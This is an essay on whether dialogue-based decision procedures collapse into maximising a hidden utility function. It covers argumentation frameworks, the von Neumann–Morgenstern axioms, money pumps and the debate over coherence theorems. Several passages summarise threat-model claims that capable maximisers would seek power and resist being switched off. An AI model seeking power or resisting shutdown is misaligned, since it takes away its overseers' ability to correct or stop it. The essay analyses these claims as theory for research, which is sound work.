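# Does every dialogical decision procedure amount to maximising a hidden objective?

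## What a dialogical decision procedure is, and why it might be a maximiser

In a dialogical decision procedure, the parties choose by exchanging reasons, and what they say can change what they choose. The parties may be separate people, a person and a computer program, or parts of a single agent that have different concerns. A jury decides roughly this way, as do a doctor and a patient who discuss a treatment.

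Dialogical decision procedures are usually contrasted with scoring procedures. A scoring procedure starts from an objective, a rule that gives every option a number, and picks the option with the highest number. It may include discussion to find out the facts behind the scores, but the objective stays the same throughout. According to a well-known argument in decision theory, the study of rational choice, any agent that avoids foreseeable losses behaves as though it were maximising some objective, whatever it believes it is doing. Dialogue would then be another way of maximising rather than an alternative to it. This matters in practice because some AI researchers have proposed dialogue as a safer alternative to machines that pursue a fixed objective.

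Some writers use "dialogical" in a stronger sense. Cox (2026), in *Dialogical Reasoning Across AI Architectures*, contrasts it with "monological" reasoning, in which a single reasoner draws conclusions from fixed premises. In Cox's sense, the parties to a dialogue can negotiate the meaning of their terms as they go, and they aim for an understanding that transforms them both. The definition above requires only that the choice can depend on what someone has said. Computer scientists have exact models of dialogue in this weaker sense.

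### How arguments settle a choice

Many of these models descend from a 1995 paper by Phan Minh Dung, which defines an abstract argumentation framework as a set of arguments and a relation of attack between them. One argument attacks another when, for example, its conclusion contradicts one of the other's premises. Once the attacks are specified, the content of the arguments no longer matters.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) sets out the standard definitions. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if, for each attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks that attacker. The grounded extension is a cautious choice of which arguments to accept, and a short loop finds it. The loop starts with the empty set, S₀ = ∅. At each step, Sₖ₊₁ contains every argument that Sₖ defends,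 and the loop stops when nothing changes. The first pass collects the arguments that have no attackers, since these need no defence. Each later pass adds any other arguments that the current set defends.

*Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) gives the example of a personal assistant program that offers its user a week at a beach resort in either Dubai or Miami. The arguments for Dubai and Miami attack each other, because the user can take only one of the holidays. At first the loop accepts neither, because each has an attacker that no accepted argument attacks. The user then states a preference for Miami, the program asks why, and the user replies that, according to Amnesty International, Dubai has unethical labour practices. This reply is a third argument, which attacks the argument for Dubai and has no attacker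 itself. The loop now accepts the reply on the first pass and the argument for Miami on the second, because the reply has defeated its only attacker.

Dung's theory also allows bolder rules for accepting arguments. "Preferred" extensions are the largest sets of arguments that are conflict-free and defend all their members. Before the user mentions labour practices, there are two, one for each resort. A credulous reasoner accepts any argument that appears in at least one preferred extension, and so finds a case for either holiday. A sceptical reasoner accepts only arguments that appear in all of them, and here there are none. The theory leaves the choice to whoever builds the system.

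So far we have taken the set of arguments as given. Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* (2017) describes how to turn the framework into a conversation. The parties build arguments from their private beliefs, and whatever they assert goes into a public "commitment store", which any of them can use to build further arguments. A speaker may also make a bare claim, ask why, concede a point or retract one. Asking why counts as an attack, because anyone who makes a claim must give a reason for it, and the claim is losing until they do. To find out who is ahead, we work back from the last reply in each line of the conversation. A statement with no attacking replies is winning, and any other statement wins only if every attacking reply to it loses.

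Modgil reports that if the parties put forward every argument that the public record supports and the rules allow, a claim wins exactly when it is accepted in the framework built from that record. For a given record, the outcome therefore doesn't depend on who spoke first or most fluently. Real speakers tire and forget things, so the order of speaking may well matter for them.

The record also commits contributors to what they have said. In another example from Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, a user defends making abortion illegal by arguing that all humans have a right to life. When asked about the death penalty, the user supports it. The program points out the contradiction, and the user narrows the principle to exclude people who have taken a life. The conversation has changed a standard by which the user judges options, and a scoring procedure has no step at which that could happen.

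It is less clear how far the formal models capture such changes. Many of them take a ranking of arguments or values as given, and an attack fails if its target ranks strictly higher than the attacker. Modgil objects that this treats preferences as fixed, consistent and external to the discussion, when people argue about them all the time. In an extended version of the theory, a reason for ranking one argument above another itself counts as an attack, aimed at the lower argument's attack on the higher. The parties can then dispute and overturn the ranking. But when Modgil wrote, the correspondence between conversation and framework was only a conjecture for these richer dialogues, and Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues still listed it as open work for inquiry dialogues in 2024.

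Language models have made these ideas easier to apply, since a model can draft the arguments that engineers once had to code by hand. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model generate the arguments while a separate, deterministic solver computes which of them to accept. If a doctor adds a contraindication to the arguments about a drug, the solver recomputes the whole argument graph and may reverse the recommendation. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Deil, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system that keeps a general framework of arguments for each option. A user who corrects that framework changes how the system handles later cases as well as the present one.

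### Inquiry and persuasion

In *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, Walton classifies dialogues by their goals. In a persuasion dialogue, the parties start out disagreeing, and each tries to win the other over by arguing from premises the other is already committed to. In an inquiry, they work together to find out whether a statement is true, or to show that the evidence does not settle it. Walton classes discussion of what to do separately, as deliberation. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues use "inquiry" more broadly, for any joint reasoning, including reasoning about decisions. The broader usage suits decision procedures, because choosing a treatment or a holiday depends on both facts and values.

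Persuaders offer only the information that helps their own thesis, and the rules of persuasion do not let them attack their own arguments. Inquirers may attack their own arguments, and they may also build a single argument together, with one supplying a premise the other lacks. Modgil's correspondence result requires the parties to state every relevant argument. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect this, along with honesty, of people who want the same answer, but it is a lot to expect of opponents.

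Persuasion is also an easier case than inquiry for someone who suspects that dialogue maximises a hidden objective. Each persuader has a thesis and can treat every move as a means of defending it, so the argument need not change either person's aim. In the inquiries that Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues have in mind, the program explores the ethical possibilities with the user without pressing for a particular verdict, and the user may come away with different values. If dialogue ever does something that maximising cannot, one would expect to find it in such inquiries.

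### Preference, lotteries and utility

Explaining the opposing view requires a few terms from decision theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates with a choice of holidays. An agent prefers one option to another if it takes the first to be more desirable, and is indifferent between them if it takes them to be equally desirable. A utility function assigns higher numbers to more preferred outcomes. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent these preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1, because so far the numbers record only the order.

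Ranking the outcomes is not enough to choose between options that involve risk. Suppose one gamble has even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another has even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, which favours the first gamble. Renumbering the best outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which favours the second gamble instead.

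The remedy is to ask about the gambles themselves. In decision theory, a lottery is an option that yields different outcomes with known probabilities. We can offer the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, then adjust the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of ¾, and we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, then Bangkok's utility is ¾. This equals the lottery's expected utility, the average utility of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities: ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾.

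The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary, much as they are for temperature. Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 4 and Cardiff at 5 would represent the same traveller equally well. For a similar reason, the numbers cannot be used to compare people. Two travellers may have identical scales even if one would love to visit Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

To maximise expected utility is to choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes this as a strategy an agent might actually carry out, by assigning values to outcomes and probabilities to the results of each action. Decision theorists often mean something weaker. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's phrase, an agent "can be represented as maximising expected utility" if there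 is some utility function whose expected values match its preferences, even if the agent has never assigned numbers to anything.

### The claim that dialogue collapses into maximising

The claim is that if an agent never follows a course of action that is foreseeably worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have taken, it must choose as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. On this view, a dialogical procedure that meets this condition is equivalent to maximising an objective, and exchanging reasons is only a roundabout way of working out what that objective recommends.

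Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is a well-known informal statement of the premise about losses. Its simplest case is an agent with circular preferences, which will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with, minus the payment. Yudkowsky also notes that a hospital administrator who saves as many lives as the budget allows will behave as if a life had a consistent price, but need not have such a price in mind. Critics, including Elliott Thornley in *There are no coherence theorems*, reject the premise itself.

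*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the claim that advanced AI systems will inevitably behave as expected utility maximisers, but describes what would follow if it were true. Any method of making these systems safe would have to work for maximisers. A sufficiently intelligent system that acted on human values would eventually have to turn them into a utility function, including values that people have never managed to weigh against each other. And for a wide range of utility functions, capable maximisers have reason to seek power over their surroundings and to avoid being switched off.

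If every competent dialogue were equivalent to maximising something, the case for dialogue would be weakened most. Modgil and Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues recommend dialogue as part of the answer to these dangers, and as a supplement to schemes in which a machine learns a person's value function by watching and asking. The dangers would remain, and they would be harder to find because nobody would have written the objective down. If the claim is false, designers have more kinds of system to choose from than the standard theory allows.

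### The town adviser

In an invented example, an adviser has to recommend one project to a town: a park, a reduced version of the park, or a library. The adviser hears two voices, one speaking for the residents' health and the other for their learning. Each voice scores every option, giving higher scores to those it considers better.

| Option | Health | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Park | 6 | 3 |
| Reduced park | 5 | 2 |
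| Library | 2 | 6 |

A point of health in one column is not worth any particular amount of learning in the other. A voice objects to ranking one option above another if it gives the first a lower score, and the adviser prefers one option to another only when neither voice objects. This is a minimal form of dialogue, in which a proposed ranking stands unless someone has a reason against it.

Both voices score the park above the reduced park, so the adviser prefers the park. The health voice objects to ranking the library above either version of the park, and the learning voice objects to ranking either version above the library. The adviser therefore has no ranking between the library and either version of the park.

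## Three meanings of "collapse"

The claim that the town adviser is really a maximiser could mean three things, each a different sense of "collapse". In the trivial sense, which is the weakest, the adviser's behaviour maximises some function that may score whole histories of what the adviser has heard and done. In the as-if sense, a single function over outcomes, fixed before anyone speaks, predicts what the adviser will recommend from different sets of projects and after different conversations. In the internal sense, the adviser represents an objective and searches for recommendations that score well on it.

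### A function for any behaviour

The trivial sense is easy to prove. Take any procedure that always responds in the same way to the same history, where the history includes everything that anyone has said or done so far. Let π(h) be the action that the procedure takes after history h, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

In a conversation of ten steps, the procedure scores 1 at each step, for a total of 10. Any other behaviour scores 0 at the step where it first departs from the procedure, so its total is at most 9. The procedure therefore maximises U. If some actions end the conversation early, a departure might earn a higher total by keeping the conversation going, but we can prevent this by giving 0 to every step from the first departure onwards.

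The procedure need not be sensible. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives the example of a robot that just twitches. It has no goal of twitching as often as possible, which might give it a reason to stop people from switching it off. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that the robot still perfectly maximises the function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its twitches and 0 to any others. The reply compares this kind of explanation to blaming a misfortune on a witch down the street. Either explanation would fit anything that happened. We have no use for the robot's function, because we must already know what the robot will do before we can write it down.

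Even an agent with circular preferences qualifies as a maximiser. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, imagines a trader who pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, and so ends up with an apple again but three pence poorer. But perhaps the trader prefers a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. With the times attached, these are six different outcomes, and the preferences are no longer circular.

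*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if we apply it to histories of actions. An even simpler way to get the same result is to give every outcome the same score. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, note that anything maximises a constant function, and that such a model makes no false predictions but no substantial ones either.

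Every dialogue and every coin toss therefore collapses in the trivial sense. This doesn't support the argument from losses, because the fruit trader counts as a maximiser despite taking the losses. If avoiding losses is supposed to establish something about an agent, it has to be something stronger than maximisation in this sense.

### One function, fixed in advance

The 1-or-0 function works because it can score anything, including the act of choosing itself. *A simple toy coherence theorem* gives a short proof for the case where the utility function may score only the final state. An agent moves from state to state for a fixed number of steps, and each action has a known result. Suppose the agent could move from any state to any other but always stays where it is. If it is maximising, the state it stays in must score at least as high as all the others. This is true whichever state it starts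 in, so all the states must have the same score. If the function may also reward steps along the way, any behaviour can be optimal again, because we can reward whatever the agent does heavily enough to outweigh everything that comes later.

The proof covers a very simple world, and it fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in. But it shows that the as-if claim is not trivial, because some behaviour fits no informative function over final outcomes.

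In practice, the fit will usually be a matter of degree. The reply to Shah suggests asking whether we predict a system more efficiently by treating it as a maximiser or as a mechanism. We could find a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is much quicker to ask what we would play if we wanted to win. The mechanical model works better for the twitching robot. A program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts the robot just as well as one that models the world and looks for the action with the best consequences, and it is shorter. Shah objected that, if the aim is to identify dangerous systems, this test would also pick out harmless ones. For many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world.

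*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) quantifies the idea as "maximum entropy goal-directedness", which measures how well a known utility function, or a class of candidate functions, predicts what a system does. The class still needs limits, because if it includes the 1-or-0 function, any predictable behaviour will count as goal-directed.

Jørgensen and colleagues tried something similar on groups of voters. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country voted on how much to pollute, and each citizen weighed the benefits of their own country's pollution against the harm from the world's total. They then altered the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might. To predict the new pollution levels, they tried treating each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. Their baseline was to predict that the levels would not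 change.

| Voting rule | Error, each country as one agent | Error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for the effect of their vote on others) | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator (one citizen, picked at random, decides) | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents cut the error by 95.0% under the first rule and by 88.6% under the median vote, but made the predictions 9.3% worse under the random dictator. A procedure with many voices can therefore behave much like a single maximiser, depending on how it combines them. I would not apply these numbers to dialogue, though, because the citizens voted without talking and had simple preferences about a single quantity. The country's utility function also had to change whenever the citizens' preferences did, and only the rule for deriving it stayed fixed.

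With less orderly preferences, ordinary majority voting can fail to produce any utility function. Bales imagines a company board on which Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member may have a utility function, but the board, voting on two options at a time, has none over X, Y and Z.

### Testing for an as-if objective

The town adviser example shows what the as-if claim rules out. Suppose the town already has a plan, and the adviser recommends a replacement only if neither voice objects to it.

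One test is to improve an option slightly. A maximiser that is indifferent between two options should choose whichever one is improved. If the library is the existing plan and someone proposes the reduced park, the learning voice objects and the library stays. If the reduced park is the existing plan and someone proposes the library, the health voice objects and the reduced park stays. A function that fits both decisions must score the two projects equally. Both voices rate the full park above the reduced one, so the full park must score higher than either project. But when the library is the existing plan and someone proposes the full park, the learning voice still objects and the library stays, so no function over the three projects fits all of this.

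If the adviser is a maximiser that penalises changing plans, a big enough improvement should normally outweigh the penalty. But raising the park's health score from 6 to 600 would not stop the learning voice from objecting, because the park would still score 3 for learning against the library's 6.

Another test is to reach the same options through different conversations and see whether the choice changes. Maximisers also change their choices when they learn something, so a traveller who turned against Dubai on hearing about its labour practices might have had the same utility function throughout. The conversations should therefore leave everyone with the same facts and differ only in details such as the order of speaking or the questions people asked. We also have to fix the agent's beliefs. As Bales points out, even with a fixed utility function, we can attribute any awkward choice to a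 strange belief if we may choose the probabilities freely.

Modgil's exhaustive dialogues pass part of this test, because the order of speaking doesn't affect their outcome. The person who narrowed a principle about the right to life is a harder case, because they might have gone on applying the broader principle to later cases if nobody had mentioned the death penalty. For the as-if claim to hold, a function written down beforehand would have to predict the person's later judgements whether or not the death penalty had come up.

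The remaining test is to add an irrelevant option. A maximiser that picks the library over the park shouldn't switch to the park because a third project, which it doesn't pick, has joined the list. Suppose our adviser now counts how many rivals each project beats without an objection, and breaks ties in favour of the oldest proposal, the library. With only the park and the library on the list, neither beats the other, so the library wins the tie. When the reduced park is added, the full park beats one rival and the library beats none, so the adviser switches to the full park. The same switch occurs if we raise the library's learning score from 6 to 7. For indifference to explain both switches, the park would have to tie with both the original library and a better one.

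Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran related tests on a real system, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to find its way to a goal square on a grid that it could see in full. Reflecting, rotating or transposing the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference to how well it did. They then added a key with no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

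That is some evidence against the hypothesis that the model's only objective was to reach the goal square. We could rescue the as-if claim by adding a small value for keys to the function. The addition is justified if the same value also predicts the model's path on grids we haven't tried yet. If we have to adjust it for each grid, we are moving back towards the 1-or-0 construction.

### Agents that value the dialogue itself

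A defender of the as-if claim can make the same move for dialogue. They can say that the adviser cares about how it reaches a decision as well as what the town gets, and that our function left this out. I don't think we can dismiss this by insisting that utility must attach to final results, because people do care about process. A defendant may prefer losing a fair trial to winning a rigged one, and saying so tells us something about the defendant.

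Writing the process into the function is sometimes informative, because it lets us make predictions that could turn out wrong. A different adviser might score projects on a single scale and add 2 points if every affected neighbourhood has had a hearing. We can predict that this adviser will accept a project that is 1 point worse for the sake of a hearing, but not one that is 3 points worse, and that it will arrange hearings when nobody has asked for them. At the other extreme, a function could give 1 to whatever decision the dialogue produces. We would have to hold the dialogue to find out what this function recommends, so it is the 1-or-0 function described more attractively.

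An agent "moved only by good reasons" could fall on either side, depending on what counts as a good reason. If a good reason is whatever moves the agent, the description fits every agent that is moved at all. But if we have an independent standard, such as the grounded extension from argumentation theory, we could assign 1 to an option if the loop accepts the argument for it, given the public record, and 0 otherwise. This function is short and fixed in advance, and it predicts choices from records.

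I still wouldn't call it an as-if collapse on that evidence alone. All the predictions come from the loop, and adding "pick the option that scores 1" makes the theory longer without improving it. The function also scores the record along with the option, so it doesn't provide a ranking of holidays or town projects that holds from one conversation to the next, which the as-if claim requires.

We can learn more by looking at what the agent does before the reasons are in. An agent that maximised this score over the whole conversation would have reason to influence the record. Records in which the loop accepts no option are bad for its score, so it might avoid asking a question that could lead to one. An agent that only follows the loop has no such reason and will ask the question. Similarly, a robot that twitches differs from one that takes steps to make sure it can keep twitching. If the agent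 does manage the conversation in this way, then saying that it values well-supported decisions adds something we didn't already know.

Bales draws a similar lesson about expected utility in general. The claim that a system maximises expected utility is informative only if we limit the utility functions the system might have, and we must base those limits on some knowledge of the system, such as how its builders trained it.

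### Looking inside the system

An as-if objective need not exist inside the agent. Suppose a planner with a definite utility function works out the best project for every possible list of proposals, writes the answers in a book and leaves. A clerk then looks up each new list and reads out the answer. The clerk's recommendations fit the planner's function perfectly and would pass all the tests above, but the clerk isn't comparing projects and may not know what the function was. The trivial sense doesn't imply the internal one either, since the twitching robot could consist of just a motor and a source of random numbers.

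Bales sets the internal question aside, on the grounds that the answer makes no difference to predicting what a system will do. That seems right as long as the as-if description holds. But if we are worried that it will stop holding, we may want to know why it holds now. For example, the planner could have scored a project that isn't in the book, but the clerk has no answer for it.

Where there are several parties, the whole may also have an objective that none of the parties has. In actor-critic, a common machine-learning design, an "actor" picks the actions that a "critic" rates highly, and the critic is trained only to predict rewards accurately. Neither maximises the actual reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues proved that, in a version with a single decision, the pair can be modelled as one agent that does. Finding no participant with a hidden objective therefore wouldn't rule out that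 a dialogue as a whole behaves as if it had one.

The internal question needs separate evidence. Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read the contents of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70% of squares correctly. They usually placed the model and its goal close to the right squares, but gave only a vague layout of the walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on these decoded maps. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were among them, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid. Many of its mistakes may therefore have been sensible attempts to reach the goal using an imprecise map. If so, an agent can pursue an objective internally and still look like a poor maximiser from outside.

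The evidence has gaps. The model's moves matched the real grid slightly better than the decoded one, possibly because the probes had to assign the model and the goal one square each when the internal representation spread them over several. More importantly, a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. When the researchers edited the internal activity, the model's choices changed only if they edited all the layers at once, and they describe the causal link as an open problem. Finding a map with a goal on it also falls short of finding an objective that the system uses to compare actions.

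Results like these will differ between systems, and arguments about preferences cannot replace them, because those arguments concern which choices are consistent with one another, not what produces the choices. Even if the argument from losses succeeds completely, it establishes collapse only in the as-if sense. Testing for collapse in the internal sense requires examining particular systems. Nobody needs to dispute collapse in the trivial sense, but it is worth disputing whether a dialogue that avoids foreseeable losses must behave as if it had one objective, fixed before the dialogue began. The answer depends on how much the axioms of expected utility require of an agent, and on which of those requirements an agent must meet to avoid such losses.

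## The argument from avoiding losses to having a utility function

A dialogue that avoids foreseeable losses must behave as if it had one objective, according to an argument with several steps. The losses in question come from dominated strategies. A dominated strategy is a course of action that ends worse, by the agent's own preferences, than another it could have taken. The argument runs as follows:

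1. A capable agent would not follow a dominated strategy in any situation that it understood in advance.
2. If an agent's preferences break any of four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), there is some situation in which it would follow a dominated strategy despite understanding the situation in advance.
3. A capable agent's preferences therefore satisfy all four axioms.
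4. For any agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the options exactly as the agent does.
5. A capable agent therefore acts as if it maximised expected utility.
6. This includes capable agents that decide by dialogue.

The argument depends mainly on three of these claims: that capable agents avoid all such losses, that breaking an axiom leads to them, and that the axioms yield a utility function. Only the last is an established theorem.

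Omohundro (2007) brought this reasoning into the study of AI in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, arguing that self-improving systems would converge on a design that follows from John von Neumann's work in economics. Omohundro (2008) concluded that even a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off and try to acquire resources unless its makers design it very carefully. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still offers the argument from avoiding losses as one reason to expect agents to behave like maximisers.

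### The four axioms

Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, with a certain outcome counting as a lottery that has only one result. Write X ≽ Y if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y if it prefers X. Write pX + (1 − p)Z for a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The axioms apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z:

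- Completeness: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can rank any two options, even if it ranks them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every p strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing the same third prospect into both sides does not change which side the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q strictly between 0 and 1 such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. The agent will give up Y for a good enough chance of X, but not for a poor enough one.

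According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u that gives each outcome o a number such that

X ≽ Y exactly when Σ P(o | X) u(o) ≥ Σ P(o | Y) u(o).

The theorem is an equivalence, so an agent that breaks even one axiom has no such function. The town adviser, who has no ranking between the park and the library, breaks completeness. A traveller adapted from an example in Hammond's *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992) breaks continuity. This traveller wants the highest possible chance of Cardiff and considers the chance of Bangkok only to break ties, so would give up a guaranteed trip to Bangkok for a one-in-a-billion chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. The preferences are complete, transitive and independent, but no utility function fits them, because Bangkok's utility would have to exceed Amsterdam's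 by less than every positive fraction of the gap between Amsterdam's and Cardiff's.

The theorem establishes what preferences with a certain structure are equivalent to. It doesn't involve trades or losses, and it leaves open what happens to agents whose preferences lack that structure. The link between the axioms and losses has to come from a separate argument, usually the money pump, a series of offers through which an agent, acting on its preferences, ends up with something worse than it could have kept.

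### A committee that pays to go round in circles

Suppose three voices settle a question by discussion followed by a majority vote. One cares most about cost, one about comfort and one about speed, and they rank three options differently.

| Voice | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A | B | C |
| Comfort | B | C | A |
| Speed | C | A | B |

A beats B by two votes to one because it ranks higher on cost and speed. B beats C on cost and comfort, and C beats A on comfort and speed, both by the same margin.

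Suppose the committee starts with A, and each voice values a step up in its ranking at more than $1. A trader offers C in exchange for A and $1, and comfort and speed vote to accept. The trader then offers B for C and $1, which cost and comfort accept, and finally A for B and $1, which cost and speed accept. The committee has A again but is $3 poorer, and if nothing changes, the next round will cost it another $3.

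Every voice has a transitive ranking and voted for two of the three swaps. Yet all three would rather have A and the $3 than A alone, so the committee has followed a dominated strategy by the standards of each of its members. Discussion doesn't prevent this if every voice keeps its original ranking, but it might if a ranking changes. For example, if the speed voice came to rank A above C, A would beat both of its rivals and the cycle would disappear.

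Cycles can also arise in one person's preferences. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in each case prefers less sugar. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three.

### What foresight changes

The trader's scheme works because the committee treats each offer as though it were the last. The resulting loss is weak evidence of irrationality, since losing to someone who knows more may not be the loser's fault. Gustafsson therefore requires that the agent know the whole series of offers from the start.

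If the committee knows the three offers and knows that refusing any of them ends the trading, it can reason backwards. It would accept the third offer, since A beats B. Accepting the second offer would therefore lead to A at a total cost of $3, whereas refusing it would leave C at a cost of $1. C beats A and is cheaper, so the committee would refuse. So the first offer is a choice between C for $1 and A for nothing. The committee accepts it and ends up with C, which a majority prefers to A even after the payment, so the pump fails.

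A different series of offers defeats this kind of foresight. The committee again starts with A, and the trader first asks for $1 to go away. If the committee refuses, the trader will offer to swap A for B at no charge, and if it refuses that too, to swap A for C at no charge. The offers stop once the committee accepts one. Working backwards, the committee sees that it would accept C at the last step, because C beats A. It would therefore accept B at the step before, because B beats C. Refusing to pay would leave it with B, and a majority prefers A minus $1 to B, so the committee pays to keep A, even though it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

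Given how the committee will vote later, paying is sensible. Gustafsson blames the cyclic preferences, which prevent the agent from relying on itself to refuse. A longer series of the same kind extracts more than $1,000,000, provided that small sums don't change the preferences. A common complaint about backward induction is that it asks agents to trust their future rationality even after they have behaved irrationally. The complaint has little force here because the recommended choice ends the trading, so no later behaviour needs to be trusted.

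The argument does need an assumption, decision-tree separability, which is Gustafsson's term for the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. A committee that agreed at the outset to refuse every offer, and then stuck to that agreement, would keep both A and its dollar. Gustafsson argues against this policy, known as resolute choice, but it will matter a great deal for agents that cannot rank all their options.

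The committee could also try to escape the argument by redescribing the outcomes. It might claim to dislike "A after paying for what it could have kept" more than it dislikes plain A minus a dollar. But unlimited redescription would excuse the fruit trader too, and it leads back to collapse in the trivial sense. Gustafsson counts two outcomes as different only if an agent could rationally prefer one to the other.

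### What the cited theorems establish

Gustafsson offers money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. Bales explains why with the example of an agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but would never risk C to get A, however small the risk. This agent will pay a penny to eliminate a chance of C, whether that chance is 10%, 1% or one in a trillion. Paying isn't a guaranteed loss, though it may look foolish, because the agent gets rid of a risk it cares about. An AI system that assigned infinite disvalue to infinitely many people suffering would behave like this, and it isn't obvious that anyone could easily take advantage of it.

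In 2023 Elliott Thornley made a broader objection. Writers on AI safety often refer to "coherence theorems", meaning results showing that any agent that doesn't act like an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes the axioms, as does that of the statistician Leonard Savage, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. "Dutch book" arguments do show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is bound to lose. But these arguments constrain only beliefs, and an agent whose beliefs obey those laws can still have cyclic or incomplete preferences.

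The best candidate for this argument is the complete class theorem. Suppose a town is planning a summer fair without knowing whether it will rain. An indoor fair is worth 4 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, an outdoor fair is worth 0 if it rains and 4 if it stays dry, and a fair under an awning is worth 1 either way. Neither of the other plans beats the awning in both kinds of weather, but tossing a coin between them gives an average of 2 whatever the weather, so the awning is dominated. There is also no probability of rain that would make the awning the best choice. The complete class theorem generalises this result: a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to the circumstances.

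This is close to what the argument needs, but the proof derives only the probabilities and assumes the utilities. It treats each policy as a list of numbers, one for each circumstance, and the planner can supply these only if it already has complete and transitive preferences. The town adviser has two scores for each project and no rate of exchange between them, so it has no single number to enter, and the geometric argument that produces the probabilities can't be applied.

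Thornley found a similar omission in Omohundro's 2007 derivation, which was meant to derive expected utility from avoiding vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. The derivation left out continuity. It also left out completeness, and so inferred a single ordering of all the options from the absence of cycles alone. The town adviser is a counterexample, because it has no cycles but also lacks a single ordering.

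### The replies to Thornley

One critic responded with a theorem that does start from the absence of money pumps. Suppose that for any two states of the world, the agent has a price it would pay to move from one to the other, and that no series of moves that returns it to its starting point costs it money overall. If it would pay to move from state 1 to state 2, and from state 2 to state 3, then its price for moving from 3 back to 1 must be negative, or the round trip would be a money pump. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but pointed out that it concludes only that the agent has no cycles. The critic accepted that no theorem meets Thornley's definition, but thought the definition strange, because all theorems have assumptions and people who summarise one in a sentence can't be expected to list them all.

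Another exchange showed how much depends on completeness. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between A and C. A trader can profit from these preferences even though they don't form a cycle. The agent starts with C, pays $1 to swap it for B, and pays another $1 to swap B for A. The trader then offers C plus $1 in return for A, and the agent accepts because any bonus settles a choice between equally good options. The agent now has C again and has lost $1. Thornley conceded the point, but the last trade depends on the indifference. If the agent had no ranking between A and C, a dollar might not be enough to make it switch.

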